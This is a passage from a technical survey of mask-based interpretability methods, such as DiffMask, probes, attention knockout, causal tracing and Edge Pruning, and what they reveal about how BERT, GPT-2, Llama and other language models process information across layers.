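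A probe may also succeed by using something other than the property of interest. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe that identifies grammatical categories with 85% accuracy, perhaps because the states encode which word it is. DiffMask's input classifiers can have the same problem because they receive the word's starting vector directly. If the classifier at the embedding layer drops every comma, it has learned that commas rarely matter for this task. The network has not yet processed the sentence at that layer, so only the tokens dropped at later layers can reveal something about its processing.

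A classifier's failure to predict that a token can be masked is also weak evidence that the network lacks this information, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the same point about probes in general. If DiffMask still keeps the hotel at layer 10, for example, the network may already have worked out that the hotel is irrelevant and stored this in the hidden states of the question's words, which the hotel's classifier never receives. So a token could drop out at a later layer than the one where the information first appears, and it could also drop out before the network acts on that information.

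The usual defence is to keep the probe simple. *Representation in large language models* argues that if a carefully restricted probe can read information, the network's later layers could exploit it as well. DiffMask's classifiers are fairly simple, and De Cao and colleagues say that other designs gave much the same results. This makes it less likely that the classifiers do much computation of their own, but it shows only that later layers could use the information. Testing whether they do requires changing the information in the state and observing the effect on the output.

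The stronger claim is justified for the digit network because its recurrent layer receives no information about the digits except those two numbers per state. The layer couldn't count the right digits without using the marking that the classifier reads. This argument doesn't apply to BERT's later layers, which have hundreds of numbers per token to draw on.

### Selectors that encode the answer

A learned selector can also mislead by encoding the answer in its choice of what to keep. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan et al., 2021) showed this for methods that jointly train a selector, which chooses parts of the input, and a predictor, which makes a prediction from those parts. One such method, L2X, classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel per image. The selector had identified the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position, and the predictor had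 learned to decode it.

To detect masks that encode the label, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on images with a random half of the pixels hidden. Random masks carry no information about the label, so the evaluator learns to predict it only from the visible pixels. Given the single pixels that L2X selected from images of digits, EVAL-X was 11.4% accurate, about chance for ten digits. On chest X-rays, accuracy with L2X's selections was 75.0% using L2X's own predictor and 54.0% using EVAL-X.

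DiffMask should be much less vulnerable to this, since the model that receives the masked input is the original one, with fixed weights, so it can't learn a code. For methods with a fixed model, Jethani and colleagues worry instead about out-of-distribution inputs. The only trainable part on the receiving side of DiffMask is the vector $b$, which could favour one class but can't store a table of codes.

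Freezing the model isn't a complete defence, though. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) froze the weights of Llama3-8B and trained a selector on its hidden states to find the tokens that hold a given fact, such as the country a city is in. The test copies in part of a hidden state from a prompt about a different city, which should change the answer if the original prompt asks for the country and leave it unchanged if it asks for something else.

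Sun and colleagues noticed that the selector could score well without locating the fact. It could check whether the prompt asked about the fact in question, intervene at an effective position if so, and otherwise do nothing. They prevented this by hiding the relevant words of the prompt from the selector. DiffMask's upper classifiers have access to comparable information, because the states they receive contain the model's answer.

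#### Leaving out the words that direct the model

Selectors can also omit inputs that determine which other inputs matter. Jethani and colleagues call these control flow features. In three artificial datasets, the sign of one variable decided which group of other variables set the label. Methods that trained selector and predictor together kept that variable in only 24% to 62% of cases, because the choice of group revealed its sign to the predictor. Their method, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random masks, which is also how the evaluator is trained, and kept the variable every time.

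Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned the idea into a formal definition. Let $V$ be a set of positions, $a$ the words at those positions, and $E_V = 1$ if the selector keeps exactly $V$. The explanation encodes if, for selections that occur with positive probability,

$$P(y \mid x_V = a,\ E_V = 1) \neq P(y \mid x_V = a).$$

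In other words, knowing that the selector chose these words says something about the label beyond what the words say.

Their example is a film review of the form "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed either by "That is it" or by an instruction to reverse the adjectives. Suppose each adjective is equally likely to be positive or negative, and half the reviews contain the reversal. If we know only that the second adjective is "hollow", the review is negative with probability 0.75. If we also know that a selector picked "hollow" because it describes the film, the probability is 1, because the selector used the closing sentence to make its choice without showing us that sentence.

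DiffMask could produce the same explanation with a fixed sentiment model. Given only "hollow", the model would probably still predict a negative review, so keeping that one word would satisfy the constraint. The depth limit gives some protection against this. Before the network has connected the closing sentence with the adjectives, a classifier lacks the information to choose which adjective to drop. It would have to keep both, along with the closing sentence, which the model needs to make the right prediction from the masked input. Only in later layers could the mask shrink to "hollow". A reader would need to compare masks across layers to see when the closing sentence dropped out, because the final mask would omit it. "Broncos" has the same function as the closing sentence in the question about practice venues.

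Later work suggests that this problem is hard to get rid of. Puli and colleagues found that REAL-X itself omits control flow features when limited to one input. They tested it on images in which a colour patch determined which of two animal pictures set the label. For every image, it selected the correct animal and left out the colour. They also asked Llama 3 to classify the film reviews and list all the words it had relied on. For more than 70% of them, it listed the adjective that described the film and left out the closing sentence.

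EVAL-X isn't a reliable detector either. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* built explanations from the words most associated with the predicted label, without examining how the model made its prediction. EVAL-X failed to flag them, and its accuracy rose as the explanations got longer, until it matched the 92.5% accuracy on full inputs.

#### The output constraint and stability over seeds

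DiffMask's constraint on the output helps with a related problem called label leakage, in which an explanation makes a class look more likely than the model predicts from the full input. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, describe a patient whose discharge notes lead to a predicted 55% chance of returning to hospital. If an explanation leaves out "denies" from "denies chest pain", the chance may appear to be 80%. They recommend methods that keep the whole output distribution close to the original, as DiffMask's divergence constraint does, instead of looking for evidence in favour of one class.

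The protection this gives depends on the margin. Going from 55% to 80% is a divergence of only 0.16, well within the 0.5 that De Cao and colleagues allowed for the sentiment model. A tighter margin would rule out such a mask but would mean keeping more tokens.

De Cao and colleagues also checked whether the masks depend on the random seed used to train the predictor. Over five runs on the sentiment model, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.05 for input tokens and 0.03 for hidden states, on a scale from 0 to 1. Schlichtkrull and colleagues measured agreement between five runs with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.65 for the question-answering network, and 0.74 and 0.79 for two networks that label who did what to whom in a sentence.

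These results make it unlikely that the masks are accidents of training. They don't rule out a shortcut that the objective rewards, because it would tend to appear in every run. Leaving out a control flow word is one such shortcut, since it shrinks the mask and barely changes the output.

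## What the masks showed about the layers of BERT and later models

In 2020, De Cao and colleagues applied DiffMask to two BERT models, a 12-layer model that graded the sentiment of film-review sentences and a 24-layer model that answered SQuAD questions. For each model, they masked the input tokens and, separately, the hidden states. The two kinds of mask often kept different tokens, and those differences are the most informative about how BERT works.

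### Masking one layer at a time

The hidden-state version of DiffMask computes a gate $z_i^{(\ell)}$ from each token's own state at layer $\ell$, sets

$$\hat{h}_i^{(\ell)} = z_i^{(\ell)}\,h_i^{(\ell)} + \big(1 - z_i^{(\ell)}\big)\,b^{(\ell)}$$

and recomputes the layers above. Each layer has its own replacement vector $b^{(\ell)}$, and the objective is the same as for input tokens.

Each layer of BERT computes its states only from the states one layer below, so all the information used for the prediction must pass through the states at layer $\ell$, one per token. If the output stays the same after the method replaces 15 of 20 states, the other five, along with any information in the pattern of kept positions, are enough to produce it.

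The mask for layer 6 applies to states that the intact lower layers computed, regardless of what the mask for layer 5 removed. Each row of a heatmap that stacks the results for all layers therefore comes from a separate run, and the heatmap shows which states suffice at each layer, not a route through the network. Suppose "great" and "superb" are each enough for a positive prediction. The mask for layer 5 could keep only the state of "great", and the mask for layer 6 only the state of "superb". Either mask alone would preserve the prediction, but applying both in a single run might leave nothing useful. Tracing a route would take interventions at several layers at once.

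The classifier for a token may be unable to detect that another state contains a copy of the same information, in which case the mask has to keep both states. Avoiding hindsight bias therefore probably makes the masks keep more states than the smallest sufficient set contains.

### Sentiment classification

On the 1,101 validation sentences, the sentiment model had an F1 of 37.9%. The score is probably low because the dataset grades sentiment in five steps, from very negative to very positive. F1 was 38.3% with 46.3% of the input tokens masked, and 38.9% with 67.6% of the hidden states masked. In a 20-token sentence, this masking would leave about 11 input tokens unmasked, or 6 or 7 hidden states in a layer.

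One point of F1 corresponds to roughly 11 sentences here, so the small gains are probably noise. The more important result is that the score didn't fall. But F1 compares predictions with human labels, so it could stay level while some individual predictions changed. The limit on divergence is better evidence that the masked model still behaves like the original.

The masks could drop determiners, punctuation and pronouns from the input across the whole validation set, but tended to keep adjectives and nouns. The dataset also has human sentiment ratings for single words, and the masks kept strongly positive and negative words for more layers than neutral ones. De Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that the explanations are plausible, meaning that they match human judgement, but not as evidence that they are faithful to what the model does.

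More surprisingly, the masks could drop both special tokens, CLS and SEP, from the input, yet the hidden states at those two positions were the most important of all. De Cao and colleagues explain that BERT can infer the markers in other layers. There is also a simpler reason to expect this for CLS. Its input vector is the same for every review, so a learned constant can replace it. The hidden state at that position differs between reviews because attention has added information from the words.

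The classifier's output layer uses only the top layer's state at CLS, so the correct attribution for that layer is known. DiffMask gave that state the highest score for 99% of the validation sentences, and the noise method of Schulz and colleagues did so for 71%.

### What the separators contain

From these results, De Cao and colleagues hypothesise that BERT uses the separator tokens to aggregate information from the sentence through attention. This aggregation seems to continue up to the last layer, because the states of almost all other tokens can be removed only at the very top of the network.

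CLS must store information about the review in some form, because that information has no other way to reach the output layer. The evidence that SEP does the same is weaker, because the sentiment classifier never reads SEP directly, and anything stored there would have to move to CLS later. The masks might also keep SEP for a reason unrelated to the sentence. All the states dropped at a layer get the same replacement vector, and most of them belong to ordinary words. If later layers depend on SEP having a particular value that is the same for every sentence, the shared vector may be a bad substitute. The registers in image models were a case of this kind, because zeroing them did great damage but replacing them with their averages did almost none.

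Two experiments could distinguish between these explanations. Replacing the SEP state with its average over many sentences would remove only information specific to the sentence. Copying in the SEP state from another review would show whether the prediction moves towards the one for that review. The second experiment is an interchange intervention, which replaces a component's value with its value on another, chosen input.

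Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, fine-tuned three newer models, GPT-2 Small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model, to answer questions about short sets of facts and rules, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They ran interchange interventions on the punctuation. They zeroed the states of the periods and question marks at one layer, then zeroed all the other states instead. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for accurate answers in 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers, 1 of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's.

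Zeroing may exaggerate the effect in GPT-2, where average activations are often far from zero, but swapping states between prompts avoids this problem. Chauhan and colleagues copied the state of the first period from a prompt that begins "Ben is purple." into a prompt about someone else, and asked "Is Ben purple?" In GPT-2, the swap worked best at layer 4. By that layer, swapping the words of the first sentence no longer had an effect. In DeepSeek, the period swap's success rate jumped from just above 20% to about 60% at layer 4 and then fell back. This pattern is what one would expect if the sentence's content moved to its period. In Gemma, swapping the period had almost no effect.

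So punctuation can hold a summary of a sentence, but whether it does varies between models, and the GPT-2 result can't settle what BERT's separators do. GPT-2 also gave an odd result that matters for any mask. Accuracy was high when the researchers zeroed every state at layer 4 except the question mark's, but low when they zeroed only the periods and kept the question mark and all the words. Accuracy fell gradually as they restored more of the other tokens, and they suspect that those tokens dilute the question mark's state. A set of states can therefore be sufficient when the rest are zeroed but insufficient when they aren't.

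### Question answering

De Cao and colleagues ran the same analysis with the larger BERT model on 10,387 SQuAD validation questions. With masks over the inputs, conjunctions dropped out at the embedding layer on average, and adpositions such as "in" and "of" at layer 1. Proper nouns usually lasted beyond layer 14. Nouns and proper nouns make up 84% of SQuAD answers, so the masks kept the words that could be answers. For example, the hotel's name in the Broncos passage lasted until layers 13 to 16.

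Punctuation was the most important word class for question answering, and the masks usually kept it beyond layer 17, although it was useless as input for sentiment. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the question-answering model uses punctuation to find sentence boundaries, which don't matter for sentiment. Since punctuation mattered in one BERT model but not the other, neither result describes BERT in general.

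The masks kept question tokens through more layers than passage tokens, both as inputs and as hidden states. At the higher layers, the input masks removed more than 95% of the tokens, and the model still gave its original answer in more than 90% of cases.

The hidden-state masks followed this course:

| Depth | What the hidden-state masks did |
|---|---|
| Embeddings and layer 1 | Dropped more states than at layers 2 and 3 |
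| Layers 2 and 3 | Kept more states |
| After layer 9 | Could drop more than half |
| Layers 13 and 14 | Could suddenly drop many more |
| All but the last layer | Always kept the separators |

The rise at layers 2 and 3 could not have appeared with the input masks, because their product of votes can only remove tokens. De Cao and colleagues relate the rise to an earlier finding that frequent tokens such as determiners accumulate information about their context. A determiner may be useless as an input word and still have a useful hidden state two layers later, as CLS does in the sentiment model.

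In this task, SEP also divides the question from the passage, which makes it even harder to tell whether BERT stores content there or needs the token as a landmark. The separators are absent from the last layer's mask because the output layer scores every position as a possible start or end of the answer, and no later layer could use the separators for anything else.

The jump at layers 13 and 14 appeared in the masks over both inputs and hidden states. De Cao and colleagues suggest that from this point some states contain enough information for the answer and the rest are superfluous. The two kinds of mask agree although they come from different training runs and the hidden-state version has no product of votes, which makes an artefact less likely. However, the protection against hindsight bias weakens once the states contain the answer. The jump may therefore mark the depth at which the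 answer becomes easy to read from the states, and be weaker evidence of when the model stops needing the other words.

When the model answered wrongly, the masks still kept the tokens of the true answer about 60% of the time. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the model still treats the right answer as a plausible option, and they found the true answer's states active in the top layers. But some wrong answers probably overlap with the right one, for instance by including an extra word, so a mask that keeps the chosen answer also keeps part of the true one. The 60% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the masks keep other names in the passage. If they keep 60% of all plausible names, the model may not have favoured the true answer over the others.

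### Decoder models

Most language models since BERT are decoders, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. They predict the next token from the last token's final hidden state, so the last token has the role that CLS has in the sentiment classifier. In *KVComm*, Shi, Chiesa and colleagues (2025) removed or kept the hidden states of single tokens in Llama-3.1-8B while it answered social-science questions, and found that the last token's state became the most critical in later layers.

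One experiment passed information between two copies of a model through hidden states instead of text. Feeding states from one copy's early layers into the other's early layers helped, but performance dropped sharply when the states entered at later layers. This suggests that the later layers take in little of the input.

#### Cutting connections

An attention knockout prevents one position from reading another. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used it on prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". Attention turns a score for each pair of positions into a weight. To stop position $r$ from reading position $c$, they set

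$$M_{rc} = -\infty$$

in every head of the chosen layers, where $M$ is a matrix that the model adds to the scores. The weight then becomes exactly zero. Unlike a mask over hidden states, this leaves the state at $c$ intact for every other position, so it tests whether information moves directly from $c$ to $r$.

Geva and colleagues tested a 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". They blocked attention from the last position to chosen words, in nine consecutive layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers. The last position thus receives information about the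 relation ("is owned by") first and about the subject afterwards.

Meanwhile, the subject's state changes across the layers. Geva and colleagues applied the model's output layer to the state of the last subject token and listed the 50 words it ranked highest. In the intermediate and upper layers, nearly half of these words were associated with the subject, based on Wikipedia text. Zeroing the output of ten consecutive early feed-forward blocks cut this share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention blocks. Replacing the subject's states with versions from earlier layers also cut the rate at which attention retrieved the answer by up to half. So the state that the last position draws on in the upper layers holds much more information than the word itself, which may be why proper nouns in BERT remained important through so many layers.

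#### Replacing everything before the last token

In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) altered the states of all tokens except the last, starting at some layer $k$. In one test they replaced the states with noise, either random vectors of the same length or the original vectors with their entries shuffled. In another they froze the states, so that all later layers read the versions from layer $k$. The models had 32 layers. The table gives the approximate layer from which accuracy matched the intact model's.

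| Task | Model | Frozen states | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | Llama 2, Mistral and Yi | 15 | 20–25 |
| Single-digit arithmetic | Llemma | 16 | Only in the top 10% of layers |
| SQuAD | Llama 2 | 20 | 25–27 |
| SQuAD | Yi | 25 | Never fully |
| SQuAD | Mistral | 30 | Never fully |

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also ran an interchange intervention on the capitals questions. In "What is the capital of Italy?", they replaced the hidden state of "Italy" with that of "France" from another prompt. This changed the answer to "Paris" when done in the lower layers, but in the top third of the model the answer was still "Rome".

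They conclude that the models first gather information from earlier tokens and then process it internally. This broadly agrees with the BERT results, where most states became removable around the middle of the network. But on SQuAD, the dataset De Cao and colleagues used, Mistral needed its earlier tokens almost up to the top layer, and in the arithmetic task, skipping attention in the upper layers reduced accuracy to chance. Replacing every earlier token with noise is also a much harsher test than a learned mask, which can keep the few states that still matter and replace the rest with a suitable vector.

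A gentler test replaces one token's state at one layer with an average. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, call this residual erasure, and took the average over many tokens of school maths problems. For an arithmetic prompt in Llama 3.1 8B, every token mattered equally until about the middle of the network, and very little after that. A question that needed two reasoning steps gave less clear results, but erasure in the upper half still had minimal effect.

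Their arithmetic result looks hard to reconcile with Llemma's sensitivity to noise almost to its last layers, but both the models and the tests differ. Erasing a single token, like leave-one-out scoring, fails to detect information that other positions also hold. Noise may do damage beyond removing information. The depth at which a state appears to stop mattering therefore depends partly on the experiment.

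Csordás and colleagues also skipped single layers of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 for the tokens up to a given position and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping layers in the upper half barely affected the later tokens, except for some layers at the very top, but the same layers were important for the prediction at the current position. A late state can therefore determine the next word and barely affect the ones after it, and a mask measures its importance only for the output in the mask's objective.

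#### Dropping states to save time

Engineers have used the same effect to speed up models on long prompts. In *SlimInfer*, Long, Yang and colleagues (2025) demonstrate it with a prompt in which the token "278" holds the answer, "$278". Llama-3.1-8B answered wrongly when they removed that token's hidden state at layer 5, but correctly when they removed it at layer 25. In the intact model, attention from the answer to that token became strong around layer 13, so the removal at layer 25 came after much of that attention.

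Long and colleagues' explanation, which they call information diffusion, is that a token's content spreads over the whole sequence as it passes through the layers, until the token's own state is redundant. Their demonstration is consistent with this, but the result would be the same if the content had moved only to the last position. A stronger test would remove the state of "278" at layer 25 together with various groups of other states, to find where the copies are.

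SlimInfer keeps the whole prompt through the early layers, then cuts it to about 8,000 tokens at layer 10, 4,000 at layer 20 and 2,000 at layer 30. This reduces the time to the first word of the answer by a factor of up to 2.53. Two of its design choices matter for interpreting masks. It always keeps the first block of the prompt, because models often direct a lot of attention there whatever it contains. A similar tendency may explain some of the importance of BERT's separators. SlimInfer also moves what it stores for dropped tokens to slower memory instead of deleting it, because a token that can be removed for one word of the answer may be necessary for a later one.

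### Tracing facts in diffusion language models

Masked diffusion language models fill in hidden positions in a text in any order. Their attention works in both directions, as BERT's does. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) studies how two of these models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, recall facts.

Their method, causal tracing, runs erasure in reverse. They hide the subject of a factual statement, which makes the model lose the answer, and then restore chosen hidden states from the intact run. The score is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

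$$\text{IE} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{intact}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

A score of 1 means full recovery. Guo and colleagues restored the subject's states in LLaDA over a sliding window of ten layers, and the score peaked at layers 0–8 and 18–25. They then restored the states in one range while holding those in the other at their corrupted values.

| Restored layers | Other range left free | Other range held at corrupted values |
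|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | 0.946 | 0.019 |
| 18–25 | 1.012 | 1.012 |

Each range looks sufficient in the first column. The second column shows that the early states help only if the late ones pass their content on, while clean late states work regardless of what happened in the layers below. The model retrieves the fact early, and the later states carry it towards the output. Independent masks at layers 5 and 20 could both keep the subject without showing that one state feeds the other.

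Guo and colleagues also found that restoring the subject's state at a single layer brought back 70% to 90% of the effect through most of the network, up to about layer 24, while restoring the state at the position to fill in did almost nothing. The two curves crossed between layers 25 and 28, and after that the position to fill in held the information. Dream-7B showed the same general pattern.

In BERT, GPT-2, Llama and LLaDA, the states of individual words matter in the lower layers, and the positions that produce the output matter most in the top layers. The depth of this change varies widely. On SQuAD, over half of BERT's states could be removed after layer 9 of 24, but LLaDA's subject states stayed important for about three quarters of its 32 layers. Some of this difference arises because the BERT figure covers all the words in a passage, while the LLaDA figure covers only the subject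 of a fact, which a good mask would probably drop last.

LLaDA's first layer also shows why a hidden state shouldn't be equated with its word. When Guo and colleagues let the subject attend only to the relation words in that layer, the layer's attention kept 84% of its effect, so the subject's state contains part of the question from the first layer. This can't happen in GPT-2 if the relation comes after the subject, because tokens can't attend to later ones. BERT has no such restriction, so a passage token's state may already contain information from the question, and a mask that drops a question token at layer 15 may be dropping information that the passage tokens already contain.

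### Removable at a layer, used below it

A state that the mask drops at layer $\ell$ may have passed its content on at a lower layer, so these maps don't show that the network ignored it. For example, suppose attention at layer 5 of a classifier copies the sentiment of "great" into the state at CLS. A mask at layer 4 has to keep the state of "great", but a mask at layer 6 can drop it, even though the prediction came entirely from that word.

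The clearest measurement of this effect comes from image classifiers. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, paired each image with a version that lacked one visual cue, such as the background behind a bird. They kept only pairs in which removing the cue lowered the score of the predicted class by at least a set amount, so the classifier certainly used every cue in the study. At each layer, they replaced the states at the cue's location with the states from the version without it, and computed

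$$W_\ell = \frac{f(x) - f_\ell(x)}{f(x) - f(x')},$$

where $f$ is the score of the predicted class, $x'$ is the image without the cue and $f_\ell(x)$ is the score after the replacement at layer $\ell$. A value of 1 means that the replacement undoes the whole effect of the cue, and 0 means that it undoes none of it.

The replacement worked in the lower layers. Higher up, $W_\ell$ became low and stayed low in 86% to 93% of the pairs, depending on the dataset and the network. The median depth at which this happened was 57% to 66% of the way through the network. A hidden-state mask above that depth could drop the cue's location with almost no effect on the output, even though the cue had changed the score. In about 80% to 88% of the pairs, the difference the cue made to the states had started spreading beyond the cue's location before the replacement stopped working.

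The percentages come from image models and cues chosen in advance, so they don't carry over to text. In the equivalent test for language, swapping "Italy" for "France" changed nothing in the top third of the model, although the question was about Italy and the answer was "Rome".

Because of this, an input mask and a hidden-state mask are more informative together than separately. For a token at some layer, the combinations have different interpretations:

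| Input token | Its hidden state at layer $\ell$ | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Needed | Needed | The position still holds content that the output depends on |
| Needed | Removable | Other positions took over the content below layer $\ell$ |
| Removable | Needed | The position has collected content from other tokens, or serves as a landmark |
| Removable | Removable | No sign of use, though another token may have done the same job |

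CLS in the sentiment model belongs in the third row, and "278" in the Llama prompt belongs in the second row at layer 25. The last row is the weakest evidence because either "great" or "superb" could end up there, depending on which one the mask happens to keep.

The masks don't show whether BERT used the hotel in the Broncos passage before layer 13, but an attention knockout could help to find out. If blocking all other tokens from attending to the hotel's states in layers 1 to 13 changed the scores of the candidate answers, BERT was using the hotel before the mask dropped it.

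## One mask for a whole task: neurons, heads and connections

DiffMask computes a new mask for every input because the words that matter differ from sentence to sentence. Neurons, attention heads and connections stay the same for every input, so an optimiser can train a single mask over them on hundreds or thousands of examples of one behaviour, such as subject-verb agreement. The mask has one trainable number per component and needs no predictor.

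A fixed mask can't encode the answer to each example in its choice of components, because it uses the same components for every example. It is also less prone to hindsight bias, since a component that one example can do without stays in the mask if other examples need it. However, the method assumes that the examples share a mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) notes that summarising a task with a single circuit doesn't show whether its examples rely on different mechanisms. If half the prompts depend on one attention head and half on another, the mask will keep both heads, even though no prompt uses the two together.

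Researchers fit these masks for two purposes. Let $C$ be the set of all components, and let $m(S)$ be the model's average performance on the task when the components in $S$ keep their own values and the mask replaces the values of the rest.

- A preserving mask looks for a small $S$ with $m(S)$ close to $m(C)$. It keeps $S$ and replaces everything else.
- A switching mask looks for a small $S$ with $m(C \setminus S)$ far from $m(C)$. It replaces $S$ and leaves everything else alone.

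Preserving and switching masks can give very different results. If either of two heads is enough for a behaviour, a preserving mask can keep just one, but a switching mask has to replace both. If the behaviour needs both heads, a preserving mask has to keep both, but a switching mask can replace just one.

### Flipping a verb with five units

In their 2021 paper on sparse interventions, De Cao and colleagues learned switching masks for a language model with two LSTM layers of 650 units each. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time and updates its hidden state at each word. The model was trained on about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia to predict the next word. For a sentence whose subject is "doctors", it should give "admire" a higher probability than "admires", and they trained the mask to reverse that order.

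Let $r_j$ be 1 if the mask replaces unit $j$ and 0 if it leaves the unit alone (one minus the usual gate). The hidden state at word $i$ becomes

$$\hat{h}_i = (1 - r) \odot h_i + r \odot b,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $b$ holds the learned replacement values. Both $r$ and $b$ are the same for every sentence. If $d$ is the verb form that the model prefers and $t$ is the other form, training solves

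$$\min_{r,\,b} \sum_{x} \frac{p(d \mid x, \hat{h}_i)}{p(t \mid x, \hat{h}_i)} \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{j=1}^{1300} \mathbf{1}[r_j \neq 0] \le \alpha.$$

The ratio starts above 1, and the intervention succeeds if it brings the ratio below 1. Hard Concrete gates and a Lagrange multiplier make the problem trainable, as in DiffMask. Trying every set of four units would take about 118 billion evaluations, not counting the search for good replacement values.

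With only this objective, the mask could flip the verb by wrecking the model's language in general. De Cao and colleagues therefore added a penalty for disturbing the model's other predictions. It is the divergence between the original next-word probabilities $p_O$ and the altered ones $p_I$, averaged over all $T$ positions:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(p_O(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, p_I(x_t \mid x_{<t})\big).$$

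They tried two versions of the intervention, one that changes the units only at the subject and one that changes them at every word before the verb. They also applied the method to gender bias, using sentences of the form "The [occupation] [verb] because [he/she]", where the mask had to flip the pronoun.

| | Choices flipped | Units replaced | Disturbance with penalty | Disturbance without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
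| Verb number, at the subject | 88.8% | 5.0 | 0.032 | 0.034 |
| Verb number, at every word | 99.3% | 3.3 | 0.075 | 0.208 |
| Pronoun, at the subject | 95.8% | 5.7 | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| Pronoun, at every word | 100% | 3.3 | 0.075 | 0.104 |

The first two columns are for masks trained with the penalty. About five of the 1,300 units were enough to flip verb number in 88.8% of cases. Across five language models trained from different random seeds, the averages were 88.7% and 4.7 units.

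De Cao and colleagues conclude that specialised units handle these phenomena, because the penalty had little effect on accuracy or on the number of units. The evidence is good when they intervened only at the subject, since other predictions changed little even without the penalty. When they intervened at every word, the unpenalised verb mask disturbed other predictions almost three times as much as the penalised one, so the penalty did affect which solution the optimiser found.

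Yair Lakretz and colleagues had earlier zeroed the same model's units one at a time and identified units 776 and 988 as encoding grammatical number. The masks that act at every word also selected unit 776 in all 25 training runs and unit 988 in 44% of them. In every run they also selected units 79 and 498, which the one-at-a-time search had missed, perhaps because these units matter mainly in combination with others.

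The masks that act only at the subject did not include unit 776 or 988. Most of the units they did replace were no longer much affected after that word, yet the verb still changed. De Cao and colleagues suspect that these units trigger a memory of number, which the model then stores elsewhere. If so, the two kinds of intervention find different parts of one mechanism.

The learned values may be more extreme than those ordinary text produces. The value for unit 776 was −1.00 for a singular verb, and most of the values for the pronoun task were 1.00 or −1.00, which are the limits of an LSTM's output. This shows that the units can control the verb, but the model may not normally use them so strongly. Another limitation is that the training and test sentences came from the same templates.

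Researchers use switching masks on transformers too. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) looks for attention heads that make a language model favour a distractor in the prompt over the correct answer. If $M(x)$ is the model's margin for the correct answer and $M^{\text{abl}}(x)$ is the margin after zeroing the chosen heads, the mask minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[M^{\text{abl}}(x) - M(x)\big] + \frac{\lambda}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \sigma(\alpha_i),$$

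where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $\sigma(\alpha_i)$ is the learned weight for zeroing head $i$ and $H$ is the set of all heads. This objective has no term for harm to ordinary prompts. Instead, the researchers ranked the heads by their learned scores and zeroed the top 80, a number that balanced recovery against harm on held-out data.

### Keeping a behaviour with few connections

Preserving masks grew out of pruning. In 2019, Elena Voita and colleagues used an L0 penalty to prune the less important attention heads of a machine translation model. According to De Cao and colleagues, Voita's team worked out what the heads did from their attention patterns and used the mask only to choose which heads to prune. GraphMask then applied gates to the connections, or edges, of a graph network, but its classifier chose a different set of edges for each input. In 2021, Steven Cao, Victor Sanh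 and Alexander Rush introduced subnetwork probing, which learns a mask that leaves a trained network just enough parts to do a chosen task.

Masking whole heads is a coarse choice, because a head may send useful information to one later component and irrelevant information to ten others. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, therefore put a gate on every connection. In a transformer, each component reads the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. Edge Pruning gives component $i$ its own version of that sum,

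$$y_i = f_i\Big(\sum_{j<i} \big(z_{ji}\,y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\,\tilde{y}_j\big)\Big),$$

where $y_j$ is the output of component $j$ (with $y_0$ the input embeddings), $\tilde{y}_j$ is its output on a counterfactual prompt and $z_{ji}$ is the gate on the connection from $j$ to $i$. The counterfactual prompt makes a small change that alters the correct answer, such as a different name. The network can no longer keep one running total for all components, so it has to store every earlier output separately, which takes more memory.

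The loss is the divergence between the original output and the circuit's output. Bhaskar and colleagues fix the share of connections to remove, which is the reverse of DiffMask's arrangement of a fixed divergence and a minimal count. If $s$ is the current share removed and $t$ is the target, the extra term is

$$\lambda_1 (t - s) + \lambda_2 (t - s)^2.$$

Training raises $t$ gradually and adjusts $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to enforce it. With gates only on connections, the method had trouble removing enough of them, so Bhaskar and colleagues gave each component its own gate, which can cut all the component's outgoing connections at once.

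They tested the method on the name task with GPT-2, using 30 sentence templates. ACDC is a greedy search that removes a connection if doing so changes the output by less than a threshold. EAP uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection. Each of the three circuits in the table left out about 96.6% of the connections.

| | Divergence, 400 examples | Time | Divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
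|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.88 | 11.3 hours | Too slow to run | – |
| EAP | 3.66 | 43 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.22 | 49 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Only Edge Pruning did better than choosing randomly between the two names, which would give a divergence of 0.69. It also recovered the correct circuits exactly in two small transformers that Bhaskar and colleagues had compiled from known programs. On easier tasks, its lead over the other methods was small.

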